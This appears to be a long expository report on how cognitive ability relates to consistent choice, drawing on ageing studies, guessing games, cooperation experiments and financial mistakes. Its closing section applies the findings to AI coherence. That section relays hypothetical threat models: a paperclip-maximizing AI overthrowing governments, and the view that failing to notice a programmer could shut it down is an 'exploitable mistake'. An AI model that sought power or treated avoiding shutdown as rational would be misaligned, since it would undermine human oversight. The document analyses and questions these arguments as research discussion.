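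Poor health does not appear to explain the decline in consistency. Kariv and Silverman (2015), in *Sources of Lower Financial Decision-making Ability at Older Ages*, found that older people in worse health, or with more difficulty in daily activities, chose as consistently as others of their age. They also conclude that the decline is distinct from other forms of cognitive decline. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the role of memory and IQ in the three-good task. It is even harder to establish, because tests measure cognitive ability imperfectly and so leave part of its influence unaccounted for.

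### What experience can make up for

Outside the laboratory, people's financial decisions often improve for decades after their fluid ability has begun to fall. In a 2009 study of ten kinds of credit transaction in the United States, Sumit Agarwal and his co-authors found that middle-aged borrowers made fewer costly mistakes, such as paying avoidable fees and interest, than younger or older borrowers. Mistakes were least common at around age 53. An article from the Association for Psychological Science explains that middle-aged people have decades of experience and their fluid ability has not yet fallen far.

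An example with invented numbers shows how the peak can come so late. Suppose a woman starts managing her own money at 20. In year t, experience improves her decisions by 20/t points, while declining fluid ability worsens them by 0.6 points every year. In the tenth year, she gains 2 points and loses 0.6. Her decisions peak when the gain equals the loss, at 20/t = 0.6, which is after about 33 years, when she is 53. There will be a peak whenever the yearly gain from experience starts out larger than the yearly loss and later falls below it.

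If this explanation is right, older people should have the most trouble when experience doesn't help much. In a meta-analysis described in the same article, age differences were largest in risky decisions that required people to learn about an unfamiliar environment. Budget experiments are unfamiliar to nearly everyone, so they may exaggerate how inconsistent older people are in daily life.

Tests of decision-making competence show a similar split. Bruine de Bruin and her co-authors reported in 2012 that older people in the Pittsburgh sample did worse at applying decision rules and resisting framing, but no worse at ignoring sunk costs. JoNell Strough and her colleagues found in 2008 that older adults were less prone to the sunk-cost error than college students. The review *Decision Making Across Adulthood* also concludes that some parts of decision-making competence stay fairly stable, but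 that older people struggle more with complex decisions when these have little to do with their own lives.

Older people are sometimes more consistent than younger people. In hypothetical choices between supermarket discount cards, when a third option was present, college students tended to favour a card they would not have chosen from the first two alone, a pattern that no stable ranking of the cards allows. Older adults showed no such tendency in three experiments.

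Older people may also decide differently without deciding worse. Science of Intelligence's *Age is just a number* summarizes a study by Florian Bolenz and Thorsten Pachur in which 122 people, aged 18 to 30 or 63 to 88, each faced 105 risky choices. Younger adults often used a rule called minimax, choosing the option whose worst outcome was better. Older adults sometimes used maximax, choosing the option whose best outcome was better. Offered $40 for certain or an even chance of $100 or nothing, someone using minimax takes the $40 and someone using maximax gambles.

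Neither rule is simpler than the other, and both ignore the probabilities. Bolenz and Pachur linked nearly 30 percent of the age difference in their data to emotion, since older people reported fewer negative feelings and used less cautious strategies. These results weaken the view that declining ability forces older people to use cruder methods. But they concern how people chose, and don't show whether the two groups chose equally well.

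### Ageing, generations and dementia

Nearly all these studies compare people of different ages at the same time, so they mix the effects of ageing with differences between generations. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points a decade during much of the twentieth century. A 70-year-old may therefore score some 12 points below a 30-year-old without having declined at all. If ability and consistency correlate at 0.2, a 12-point difference would predict a consistency gap of about 0.16 standard deviations, less than half the gap in the Dutch panel. Older people may also have had less schooling and less practice with computers.

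Following the same people for years avoids this problem but creates others. Participants get better at tests they have taken before, and those whose minds are failing tend to drop out, so such studies can understate decline. In the interview *Cognitive Function and Decision Making*, the researchers who studied 12- to 90-year-olds said they would ideally follow a very large sample throughout life.

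Dementia is a separate difficulty. Agarwal and his co-authors estimate that about half of Americans in their eighties have dementia or a milder cognitive impairment. Brain damage can affect consistency. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* cites research in which patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, violated GARP and transitivity more often than other people.

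A few people with undiagnosed dementia can lower the average for a whole age group. Suppose nine out of ten older participants have a CCEI of 0.90, just like younger ones, while the tenth chooses at random and scores 0.66. The group's average falls to about 0.88, though healthy ageing has had no effect. Tymula and her colleagues studied healthy people, so this is a less likely explanation of their result, but screening can miss early dementia. Researchers could learn more from the spread of scores than from the average, because the spread shows whether most older people score slightly lower than the young or a few score much lower.

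## Number-guessing games: ability and strategic reasoning

A person choosing between gambles or bundles of goods needs to know only what she wants and what is on offer. In a game, her best choice also depends on what other people do. Economists often use a guessing game to study how people reason about each other's choices. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins a prize.

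### Levels of reasoning

If people guessed at random, the average would be about 50. A player who expects this should guess two-thirds of 50, or about 33. If she expects everyone else to have thought of that, she should guess two-thirds of 33, or 22. Rosemarie Nagel, who ran the first experiments on the game, used these steps in 1995 to define levels of reasoning. A level-0 player guesses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k.

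| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50 on average | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 0.9 |

The guesses approach zero, the game's only Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only her own choice. If everyone guesses zero, they share the prize, and a player who switches to a higher number loses. If everyone in a large group guesses 30, however, the target is 20, so a player who switches to 29 wins the whole prize.

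A player can also reach zero without assuming that anyone guesses at random. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and there is no reason to guess higher. If everyone sees this, the target cannot exceed 44.4. If everyone sees that too, it cannot exceed 29.6. Each step requires more confidence in the other players' reasoning.

### Why zero usually loses

Suppose that 30 of 100 players guess at random and average 50, while 40 level-1 players guess 33 and 30 level-2 players guess 22. The average is 34.8, so the target, two-thirds of the average, is 23.2. The level-2 players are close to it, but a player who worked out the equilibrium and guessed zero would miss by 23, more than the level-1 players, who miss by 10. Zero wins only if nearly everyone else guesses close to zero.

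Distance from equilibrium is therefore a poor measure of incoherence. A player who guesses 33 because she expects random guesses has a clear goal and makes the best guess given that belief. Her preferences may be coherent even if her belief is wrong. Guesses above 67 are the exception, because 67 would do at least as well whatever the others guessed.

Wrong beliefs about other players cannot explain everything, though. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) describes an experiment by Bosch-Rosa and Meissner in which each person made both guesses in a two-player version and collected both players' earnings. Each guess earned more the closer it came to the target. With a target of two-thirds of the average, someone who guesses 30 twice misses by 10 both times, and only guessing zero twice puts both guesses exactly on target. Yet 69 percent of people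 chose something else, even though they had no other player's reasoning to predict.

### Test scores and first guesses

Burnham, Cesarini and colleagues (2009) found in *Higher cognitive ability is associated with lower entries in a p-beauty contest* that people with higher cognitive ability guessed closer to the equilibrium. *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) reports that Burnham and colleagues measured ability with a 20-minute test and that low scorers guessed close to 50 on average.

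Random guessing would produce an average of 50, so some low scorers may not have understood the game. Decision noise can also look like shallow reasoning. Suppose a player works out that she should guess 22, but 30 percent of the time she loses track and picks a number at random. Her average guess will be about 30, which makes her look closer to level 1 than level 2.

Ability may matter most when the game is new. Schnusenberg and Gallo (2011), in *On Cognitive Ability And Learning In A Beauty Contest*, had 166 undergraduates in Florida play three rounds. Students who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test guessed lower in the first round, but in later rounds the scores mattered less than what students learned from playing. The winner received only a small improvement in their grade.

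### Ten rounds in Arizona

A much larger experiment, reported in *Cognitive ability, character skills, and learning to play equilibrium* (Gill and Prowse, 2015), found the opposite pattern, with differences that grew as people played. Gill and Prowse gave 780 students at the University of Arizona 60 of Raven's matrices and divided each session into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. They then formed groups of three made up of only high scorers, only low scorers, or a mixture. Each student knew which half each member of the group came from.

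Each group of three students played ten rounds. The student whose guess was closest to 70 percent of the group's average won $6, and after each round everyone saw all three guesses. In the first round, high scorers guessed 42.9 on average and low scorers 43.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the tenth round, the average guess was 4.3 in groups of high scorers and 8.2 in groups of low scorers.

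| Last two rounds | Three high scorers | Mixed | Three low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guessed zero | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| Group's average was 2 or less | 54% | 37% | 31% |

The lack of a difference in the first round may be due to the small size of the groups. With three players, a student's own guess makes up a third of the average, which makes the best reply harder to work out. The students also came from one university, so the two halves differed by only 7 matrices out of 60.

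In the mixed groups, the average guesses of high and low scorers differed by only 0.4 over the ten rounds, but high scorers earned $3.56 more, in a game that paid the average student $20. They were better at choosing the right number for the round, which often meant not guessing too low. Suppose the other two members guess 30 and 50. If a student guesses zero, the target is 18.7 and the player who guessed 30 wins. If she guesses 25, the target is 24.5 and she wins.

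To describe how students learned, Gill and Prowse adapted the levels to repeated play. A level-0 player copies the group's average from the previous round, a level-1 player guesses 70 percent of it, and each further level multiplies the guess by 0.7. After an average of 20, the guesses at levels 1 to 4 are 14, 10, 7 and 5. Players can also move up one level during the game in this model. The table shows the estimated average levels.

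| | Fewer high-scoring opponents | More high-scoring opponents |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 1.76 | 1.97 |
| Low scorers | 1.63 | 1.52 |

High scorers reasoned further ahead when they faced more able opponents, while low scorers did not reliably adjust. The more able truck drivers also adjusted more to how their partners had behaved.

The model assumes that high and low scorers make equally large random errors. A similar assumption produced a misleading link between ability and risk aversion in Denmark. Most good guesses in this game are near zero, so random errors mostly push guesses up. If low scorers made larger errors, the model could assign them too low a level. It does allow for occasional wild guesses, which should limit the problem. Noise is also unlikely to explain why high scorers change their level depending on their opponents.

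Students would have earned more by reasoning further. In simulations based on the model, level-2 players earned about 40 percent more than level-1 players, and the highest earners were always at level 3, at level 4 or switching between the two. High scorers in mixed groups earned $4.61 less than the most profitable type, and low scorers $7.75 less. But even a level-4 player guesses about a quarter of the previous average, which is well above zero in the early rounds.

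A later experiment suggests that the ability to work out the equilibrium differs from the ability to judge when to use it. In *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior*, Gill, Knepper and colleagues (2024) had 141 students at Purdue University play the same game, complete a set of matrices and take a test of judgment, which asked how best to handle difficult situations at work. Students who scored higher on either test reasoned at higher levels. But those who did better on the matrices guessed zero more often, while those with better judgment guessed it less often. As a group's guesses fell, students with better judgment were slower to jump to zero, a guess that is often unprofitable while others are still learning.

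### Does a person have a fixed level?

If a person's level measured their strategic ability, it should be similar in different games. Georganas and colleagues tested this with four games in which players try to undercut each other and six two-person guessing games. Levels were fairly consistent among the undercutting games but not among the guessing games. Someone who reasoned further than another player in the undercutting games was no more likely to do so in the guessing games. Scores on quizzes of strategic reasoning and general intelligence mostly did not predict levels.

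People may use different rules of thumb in different games, and some may not involve predicting the opponent. When Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that one guess was best whatever the opponent did, very few people chose it.

Even when levels reflect reasoning about others, they show only a minimum for how far a person can reason. A player who could take ten steps of reasoning will take only two if she expects everyone else to take one. Chen, Fong and Lin therefore told people that they were playing against fully rational computers, which gave them an incentive to reason as far as they could. The experiment used a guessing game and a very different four-player game. People reached higher levels against the computers than against choices that humans had made, and those with higher cognitive reflection scores reached higher levels.

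About 38 percent of people had the same level in both games against the computers, compared with about 32 percent expected by chance. Against human choices, levels matched no more often than chance. Some of the instability therefore seems to come from changing beliefs about opponents, but a match rate 6 points above chance is weak evidence for a lasting trait.

Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical. In *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, they studied five classes of games and found that people's levels of reasoning changed both within and between classes. In their view, this is not easily explained by changing beliefs, confusion, random choice or low cognitive ability. A single guessing game is therefore a weak test of how well someone reasons about other people. The link with ability is more reliable in comparisons between large groups.

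### Intelligence and cooperation

The repeated prisoner's dilemma tests strategic reasoning differently, because both players can gain by cooperating. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues used a version in which each player earns 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player earns 12. After each round there is a 75 percent chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average.

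Suppose a player cooperates until her partner defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. Against a partner with the same strategy, she earns 4 × 48 = 192 points on average, whereas always defecting would earn her 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. Against a partner who always defects, she earns 12 + 3 × 25 = 87, whereas always defecting would earn her 100. If every partner uses one of these two strategies, starting with cooperation earns more on average when the chance of meeting a partner who does the same is above 13/80, or about 16 percent. A player who always defects may therefore be responding sensibly to partners she expects to defect.

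In an experiment reported in 2019, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos measured people's intelligence with Raven's matrices, split them at the median and had each half play a game of this kind among themselves. Only the high-intelligence groups converged to cooperation. In a 2022 paper they traced the difference mainly to what they call transition errors, in which a player fails to update her plan after seeing what her partner did. For example, a player who intends to copy her partner's last move makes a transition error if he defects and she carries on as though he had cooperated. They distinguish this from an action error, such as choosing "defect" by mistake when she means to cooperate.

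Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues later used a similar design but grouped their 256 participants in Nottingham by choice consistency. People played 30 repeated games with others from the same quarter of the consistency ranking, without knowing how they had been matched. In the first round, neither consistency nor matrix scores predicted who would cooperate. By the later games, the most consistent quarter cooperated nearly 80 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for everyone else.

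The economists estimated each player's strategy and how often she departed from it.

| | Other three quarters: first half | Second half | Most consistent quarter: first half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action errors | 12.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 2.4% |
| Transition errors | 3.9% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Players who always defected | 39% | 40% | 22% | 15% |

Small error rates matter because one accidental defection can end cooperation. Suppose two players both intend to cooperate throughout a four-round game, making eight choices between them. They will avoid an accidental defection 49 percent of the time if the action error rate is 8.5 percent, and 82 percent of the time if it is 2.4 percent.

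The higher-scoring groups thus learned to cooperate whether people were grouped by consistency or by intelligence. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues have good evidence that consistency reduces action errors. Their claim that intelligence instead reduces transition errors rests mainly on the 2022 paper, which studied different people and did not measure consistency.

The division between the two kinds of error is also less clear than the economists suggest. In the second half of the session, the most consistent players made about half as many transition errors as the others, a statistically significant difference. In the first half, the difference in transition errors was no longer significant when the economists used a second model, which assumed that players tend to keep the same strategy from one set of games to the next. In that model, the most consistent players also no longer reduced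 their action errors significantly more than the others.

The main comparisons of cooperation and earnings do not adjust for matrix scores, so intelligence may explain part of the gap between the groups. Consistent players also had the advantage of consistent partners. In Gill and Prowse's mixed groups, abler students earned more than less able students in the same game. The Nottingham experiment had no mixed groups, so it cannot show whether a consistent person would do better than others when her partners are careless.

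## Finnish investors and American borrowers: ability and financial mistakes

Experiments usually involve small sums, while tax, share and credit records show what people do with their savings. But these records rarely show what a person wanted. Someone who keeps all his money in a savings account may be cautious, or may need it next month. In the strict sense, a financial mistake is a choice that leaves a person with less money than another available choice would have, whatever his attitude to risk. For example, someone might pay interest on a purchase when another of his cards would have charged none, which is like choosing a dominated gamble in an experiment.

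### Test scores and share ownership in Finland

Finland has compulsory military service for men, and nearly all of them take a 120-question test of mathematics, verbal ability and logic at about 19 or 20. The armed forces convert the result into a score from 1 to 9, with each step worth about 7.5 IQ points. In *IQ and Stock Market Participation*, Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2009) matched the scores of 158,044 men living around Helsinki to their tax returns and to the official register of shareholdings. Most of the men took the test years before they could have invested much, so owning shares cannot have raised their scores.

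CFA Institute's *IQ and Stock Market Participation* (2012) summarizes the version of the paper published in a journal in 2011, which has slightly different figures. Of the men with the lowest score, 10 percent took part in the stock market, compared with 47 percent of those with the highest. After the economists adjusted for 67 characteristics, including income, wealth and occupation, the gap was still 20 percentage points. It was just as wide among the richest tenth of men, so lack of money cannot be the whole explanation.

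The adjustment may remove too much, because a high score at 19 can lead to a degree and a well-paid job, which make a man more likely to invest. Differences in such circumstances, mainly wealth, education and income, accounted for about 64 percent of the original gap. But some of the remaining gap may also reflect education, because the economists did not know how much schooling each man had and instead used the average for people of his age in his postcode.

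Comparing brothers helps control for family background. Among 1,997 pairs, differences in score did not reliably predict which brother owned shares, but they did predict which had bought some between 1995 and 2002. Grinblatt and colleagues suggest that gifts from parents obscured the difference in ownership, since many brothers with very different scores had identical shareholdings.

They also found that a brother's score predicted whether a man owned shares as well as the man's own score did, which suggests that family matters a good deal. Brothers' scores correlated at only 0.40, so if only a man's own ability mattered, his brother's score should have predicted at most about half as well. Something else that brothers share, such as parents who invest, probably explains part of the link between scores and share ownership.

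### Is it a mistake to own no shares?

In standard economic theory, everyone should own at least a few shares, however much they dislike risk. Suppose shares return 5 percentage points a year more than a savings account on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A man with €10,000, whose utility is the logarithm of his wealth, moves €100 from savings into shares. He gains an extra €5 a year on average, and would pay only about 2 cents to remove the added risk. If he were ten times as averse to risk, he would pay 20 cents. The amount he would pay grows with the square of the amount invested, so the average gain is larger if the investment is small enough.

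He might still stay out because the fee for an account exceeds €5 or because he distrusts the market. He might also consider the €100 separately from the rest of his wealth and dislike the thought of losing €20 of it. Owning no shares is therefore weak evidence of a mistake.

Differences in risk tolerance do not explain the Finnish gap well either. Among men who owned shares, those with higher scores did not put a larger fraction of their wealth into them, although they should have if they simply minded risk less.

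CFA Institute reports another argument for low scorers avoiding shares, which is that they would invest badly, but the difference in returns is too small to justify avoiding shares altogether. At the same level of risk, the men with the lowest score earned at least 0.21 to 0.33 percentage points a year less than those with the highest, while shares have historically beaten safe assets by several points a year.

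Poor diversification is easier to call a mistake, because an investor who puts all his money into one company could reduce his risk by spreading it over many, without lowering his average return. Higher scorers owned shares in more companies and were more likely to own a mutual fund. Each step down in score was associated with a 3.5 percent increase in the variance of returns, or about 30 percent over the whole scale. Diversifying would have avoided most of this extra risk.

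### Selling winners and keeping losers

Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, which economists call the disposition effect. Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2011), in *IQ and Stock Market Trading*, examined nearly eight years of Finnish trades and found that higher ability reduces this habit but leaves most of it in place. Suppose a man is about to sell one of two shareholdings and is equally likely to choose either. If one of them has lost more than 30 percent, the chance that he sells it falls from 50 percent to 20 percent if he has the lowest IQ score and to 29 percent if he has the highest.

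Selling winners and keeping losers raises an investor's taxes. Suppose he has two holdings, each worth €1,000, and he bought one for €600 and the other for €1,400. At a tax rate of 30 percent, selling the first creates a tax bill of €120, while selling the second saves him €120 if he has other gains to set the loss against. Much of the €240 difference is tax postponed until he sells the first holding, but he can invest the money in the meantime. Higher-scoring investors were more willing to sell their large losers, especially in December, when investors usually sell to reduce the year's tax. Keeping a loser is not always a mistake, since an investor may have good reason to expect it to recover.

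Investors with higher scores were also less likely to follow the crowd when buying or selling. Those with the highest score earned 14.8 percent a year, 2.2 percentage points more than investors with below-average scores, though this difference could be due to chance. It grew to 4.9 points when the economists gave more weight to periods in which more of each group was in the market. *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (2012), the published version, reports that higher scorers also traded at better prices.

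The 4.9-point gap may come largely from one episode. Higher scorers were buying into technology shares until the second half of 1999, while lower scorers made up most of the new buyers around the peak in 2000 and during the decline that followed. A single boom is not enough to show that higher scorers can time the market in general.

### Fund fees and paying for advice

Fees give a cleaner test than returns because investors can know them in advance. Grinblatt, Ikäheimo and colleagues (2015), in *IQ and Mutual Fund Choice*, studied the funds that about 7,500 Finnish men held each year from 2004 to 2008. This time the data included whether each man had a university degree, had a business degree or worked in finance, which helped address the objection that test scores merely stand in for education or financial knowledge.

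One way to overpay was to buy a balanced fund, which holds both shares and bonds. It cost 0.43 percentage points a year more than buying a share fund and a bond fund separately in the usual proportions, or €43 on €10,000. Among men who held both kinds of asset, an extra 30 IQ points lowered the probability that a given holding was a balanced fund by 3.5 percentage points. A university degree lowered it by 3.6 points and a business degree by 1.9. But higher scorers seemed to like balanced funds when the fees were no higher.

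Lower scorers may have paid more to get advice. They more often bought funds through bank branches, which charge more but advise customers, and this may be good value for a man who finds investing difficult. To allow for this, Grinblatt and colleagues compared funds of the same type from the same company. They also sent a research assistant, posing as a customer, to the five largest companies, and every adviser said that the service was the same whichever fund the customer bought. In these comparisons, higher scorers still chose the cheaper funds, but the effects of education were no longer clear.

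Advice therefore explains only part of the link. Advice might even cause some of the overpayment, if bank advisers steer less confident customers towards expensive funds. The difference in fees is modest, since the most able investors paid at most about 10 percent less than the least able.

### A credit card error and a home loan error

In *Cognitive Abilities and Household Financial Decision Making*, Agarwal and Mazumder (2010) studied financial mistakes that preferences could hardly explain. They matched the test scores of people who were in the American military in 1993 to a large lender's records from 2000 to 2002. The test combines two mathematics sections with two verbal ones. The two mistakes they studied were among the ten that Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2009) used to compare borrowers by age in *The Age of Reason*.

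The credit card error involved people who moved their whole debt to a new card with a low introductory rate. New purchases on that card carried a high rate, and the lender applied payments to the low-rate debt first. The old card now had no debt, so purchases on it were interest-free if the customer paid for them within the month.

Suppose a woman moves $2,000 of debt to a new card at 2 percent a year, and the rate on purchases is 18 percent. She spends $300 a month and pays back $300 a month. If she makes her purchases on the old card, she pays no interest on them. If she uses the new one, each payment reduces the 2 percent debt while her purchases accumulate at 18 percent. After six months she has paid about $87 more in interest, ignoring compounding and minimum payments. A 2009 American law has since removed most of this problem by requiring lenders to apply payments above the minimum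 to the debt with the highest interest rate first.

Of the 480 customers who fitted this description, about a third used the right card from the start, another third switched to it within six months, and slightly more than a third never did. Everyone above the 70th percentile on the military test eventually used the right card, while most of those below the 50th did not. People who scored one standard deviation higher started using it about six weeks sooner.

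The home loan error was more expensive. The lender set its interest rate by the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, with steps at 80 and 90 percent. Suppose a man wants to borrow $170,000 against a house he thinks is worth $200,000, a ratio of 85 percent. If the lender values the house at $180,000, the ratio is 94 percent. The lender then moves him to a higher rate, and the loan officer may add a penalty because the borrower's estimate was wrong.

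For Agarwal and Mazumder, the mistake was accepting the higher rate, not misjudging the value of the house. The applicant could see both the standard rates and the rate he was offered, and he could decline at no charge and apply again with the right figure. Accepting raised the rate by 2.69 percentage points on average, which adds $3,771 to the cost of a five-year loan of $50,000. Among about 1,390 borrowers, 14 percent made this mistake, and none of them had scored above the 69th percentile.

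The table shows how much the chance of each mistake changed when the score was one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for finances, education and other characteristics.

| Test score | Never found the right card | Accepted the penalized loan |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test | −24 points | −11 points |
| Arithmetic reasoning | −12.5 points | −4.9 points |
| Mathematics knowledge | −13.4 points | −4.8 points |
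| Word knowledge | −1.3 points\* | −2.7 points |
| Paragraph comprehension | −0.2 points\* | −0.6 points\* |

\* Too small to distinguish from zero.

Mathematical ability thus predicted both errors, while verbal ability mattered little. This agrees with Sinayev and Peters's finding that numeracy predicts financial outcomes. It also makes it unlikely that most of the borrowers who made mistakes had trouble reading the terms. Adjusting for education made almost no difference, but the records gave people's schooling while they were in the military, and some may have studied later. The economists also did not measure financial knowledge, which people who are good at mathematics may pick up more easily.

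Patience is another possible explanation. In an online appendix, Agarwal and Mazumder used a national survey to show that people with higher mathematics scores were more patient, while verbal scores again made no difference. An impatient borrower might take an expensive loan rather than apply again, and that might be the right choice for someone who needed the money that week. So the home loan error is a little less clear-cut than the credit card error, where the right choice involved no delay.

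### Seventeen biases in one American sample

Credit records reveal one error at a time, but Stango and Zinman (2020), in *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, tested 845 Americans for 17 biases and retested them three years later. The biases included GARP violations on a budget task like the Dutch one, present bias, overconfidence, limited memory and misjudging compound interest. The median person showed 10 of the 17. Nobody showed all of them, and 95 percent showed at least six.

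After correction for measurement error, the average correlation between a bias and a cognitive test was −0.25. Abler people therefore had fewer biases on the whole, but the number of biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated. Two biases, aversion to losses and aversion to bets with unknown odds, were stronger in people with higher scores. The result for losses conflicts with the Chilean finding that abler students were less averse to small gambles, because the survey's measure of loss aversion also reflects dislike of small risks.

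Stango and Zinman sorted the biases, cognitive skills, personality, patience and attitudes to risk into eight groups of traits that tended to occur together. To see whether the biases mattered, they used all eight groups to predict six outcomes, including an index of wealth, saving and hardship. People with poor cognitive skills tended to be overconfident and to make errors about probability and interest, and people with these traits had worse outcomes. The survey counted financial literacy as a cognitive skill, so its results cannot separate ability from financial knowledge.

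Some biases predicted outcomes even after controlling for the skill group. Present bias and impatience were associated with worse finances. A group that combined poor memory and attention with present bias and low conscientiousness was also associated with worse finances, and its link to at least five of the six outcomes was strong. Inattention may therefore cause problems that low ability does not explain, although the analysis cannot separate it from the personality traits in the same group.

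GARP violations fell into another group, with dominated choices and poor memory, separate from cognitive skill. This group had no strong link with any of the six outcomes. The result is hard to reconcile with the Dutch panel, where more consistent people were wealthier. It also depends on how the economists grouped the traits. A later version, *We are all behavioral, more or less*, leaves cognitive skills out of the grouping and reduces the biases and preferences to four groups.

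### Costly errors by able and experienced investors

No one who scored near the top of the military test made either of Agarwal and Mazumder's mistakes, but able people make other mistakes. In an experiment published in 2010, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian asked people, including Harvard and Wharton students and staff, to divide $10,000 among four funds that tracked the same share index. The funds held practically the same shares, so the cheapest was the best choice for anyone. Most people put money in the more expensive funds even when the experimenters showed them the fees, and many chose by past returns even though these covered different periods. As Grinblatt and colleagues note, participants' SAT scores were unrelated to the fees they paid, though the participants probably differed too little in ability for a modest link to show up.

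Grinblatt and colleagues cite two studies in which highly educated, wealthy and more experienced investors preferred funds with high charges. They also cite a 2007 American study by Jay Zagorsky as showing that people with higher IQs were more likely to reach their credit limit, miss payments or go bankrupt, but Zagorsky described a curved relationship, in which a higher score sometimes raises the risk of financial trouble and sometimes lowers it. These outcomes are also less clearly mistakes, since illness or job loss can bankrupt a careful person.

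Feedback may explain why able people avoided the credit card error but not high fund fees. Customers who used the wrong card saw an interest charge on their next statement, and almost half of them switched to the right one within six months. Funds deduct their fees from investors' returns without sending a bill, so investors can overpay for years without anything prompting them to check.

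## What the human evidence implies for AI systems

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect more capable systems to behave more coherently. They reason that a trader can exploit someone with circular preferences, that a more capable system should make fewer exploitable mistakes, and that a system that makes none will act as if it were maximizing a single utility function. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an argument of this kind in 2008. This matters because a powerful system that pursues one goal relentlessly could do great harm if the goal is even slightly wrong. In the usual example, a company tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI overthrows governments to make more.

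### The case for expecting coherence

The inference from avoiding mistakes to maximizing utility relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences among gambles form an ordering, satisfy independence and respond smoothly to changes in the odds, the agent ranks gambles as if by expected utility. People who accept the inference add that an agent whose preferences violate one of these conditions can give something up and get nothing in return, as in the swaps that exploit Allais's preferences.

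The strongest version of the case relies less on the theorem than on how companies build AI. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, contributors argue that developers select for systems that get things done, not for intelligence itself. A system that undermines its own plans will do badly in training and lose customers to one that doesn't. One contributor expects that general systems will eventually stop making exploitable mistakes, such as failing to notice that a programmer could shut them down.

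This argument is most convincing for long projects. A system that spends weeks designing a bridge must make its later decisions fit its earlier ones. But it only has to be coherent about the bridge, and could do the job well without settled preferences about anything else.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorem puts no limit on what an agent can want and doesn't require it to pursue goals in the ordinary sense. For example, a robot that only spins in circles perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which the robot does what its program dictates, and 0 to every other history. Yet the robot has no plans and would do nothing to stop someone switching it off. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that because the same construction works for any behaviour, coherence alone does not imply that a system will pursue goals.

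Just as researchers who apply GARP must assume that people want more of the goods, anyone who predicts that an AI will seek money or power must assume that it cares about something those would help it get. Developers train systems to achieve results, so this assumption may well be true, but then we should expect goal-seeking because of the training, not because of the theorem.

An agent can also avoid exploitation without having a complete ranking, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023. An agent might have no preference between a trip to Rome and a trip to Paris, even if someone adds €10 to the Rome trip. It might then swap Rome plus €10 for Paris, and Paris for Rome, and so lose €10. It can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up. No utility function represents its preferences, because if Rome and Paris had equal utility, the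 agent would prefer Rome plus €10 to Paris.

### From people to machines

The human evidence only modestly supports the inference, because the link between ability and consistency is weak. People also share one biology and differ within a narrow range of ability, so a trend among them is a poor guide to systems that work differently and may be far more capable. Even among people, the trend may level off, as it seemed to by age 11 in the snack experiment.

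GPT-3.5, an early language model, was more consistent than most people on a simple test. Yiting Chen, Tracy Xiao Liu and their co-authors reported in 2023 that it had an average CCEI above 0.997 on budget choices about risk, time, sharing and food, according to *Revealed Rationality* (2026). The Dutch panel averaged 0.881. GPT-3.5 was far less capable than today's models, so high consistency evidently doesn't require great ability. But each test involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. In a 2025 study by Wen, telling models to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert also made them satisfy GARP much less often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

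Correlations between people also don't show how someone's preferences would change if their ability rose, and comparisons between AI models have the same weakness. A newer model usually differs from an older one in size, data and training, so any of these could explain why it is more coherent.

Greater consistency may just mean fewer random mistakes, as on the Danish price lists. An AI system that stops making such mistakes will get better at whatever it was already doing, but it won't acquire a new goal. This is only partly reassuring, because a harmful preference that random mistakes had obscured would also have more effect. Coherent systems can also have different preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that every model tested was averse to risk, but to very different degrees.

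Developers can also train a model directly for consistency, whatever its general ability. *Revealed Rationality* describes an experiment in which Aguiar and Kashaev trained a forecasting model on artificial data that satisfied GARP and found that it predicted consumers' choices much better. The training improved the model's forecasts of people's choices, not the coherence of its own, but a developer could similarly reward a model for making coherent choices. The weak link between cognitive ability and coherence in people therefore doesn't limit how coherent AI systems could become.

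Greater ability could even make behaviour look less coherent. More capable agents may have more complicated aims, and they may randomize on purpose, as Caliari suggests some people do. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability is the only strategy that no opponent can exploit. If Stanovich is right about dysrationalia, the ability to reason well also doesn't guarantee the habit of doing so.

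### Ranking ants, companies and chess programs

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, the opposite of the usual inference. He tested this "hot mess" theory with 14 acquaintances who had, or were studying for, a PhD and had worked in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, for a total of 60 entries. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One person both wrote a list and ranked intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his theory. Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, entries with higher average ranks for intelligence had lower average ranks for coherence.

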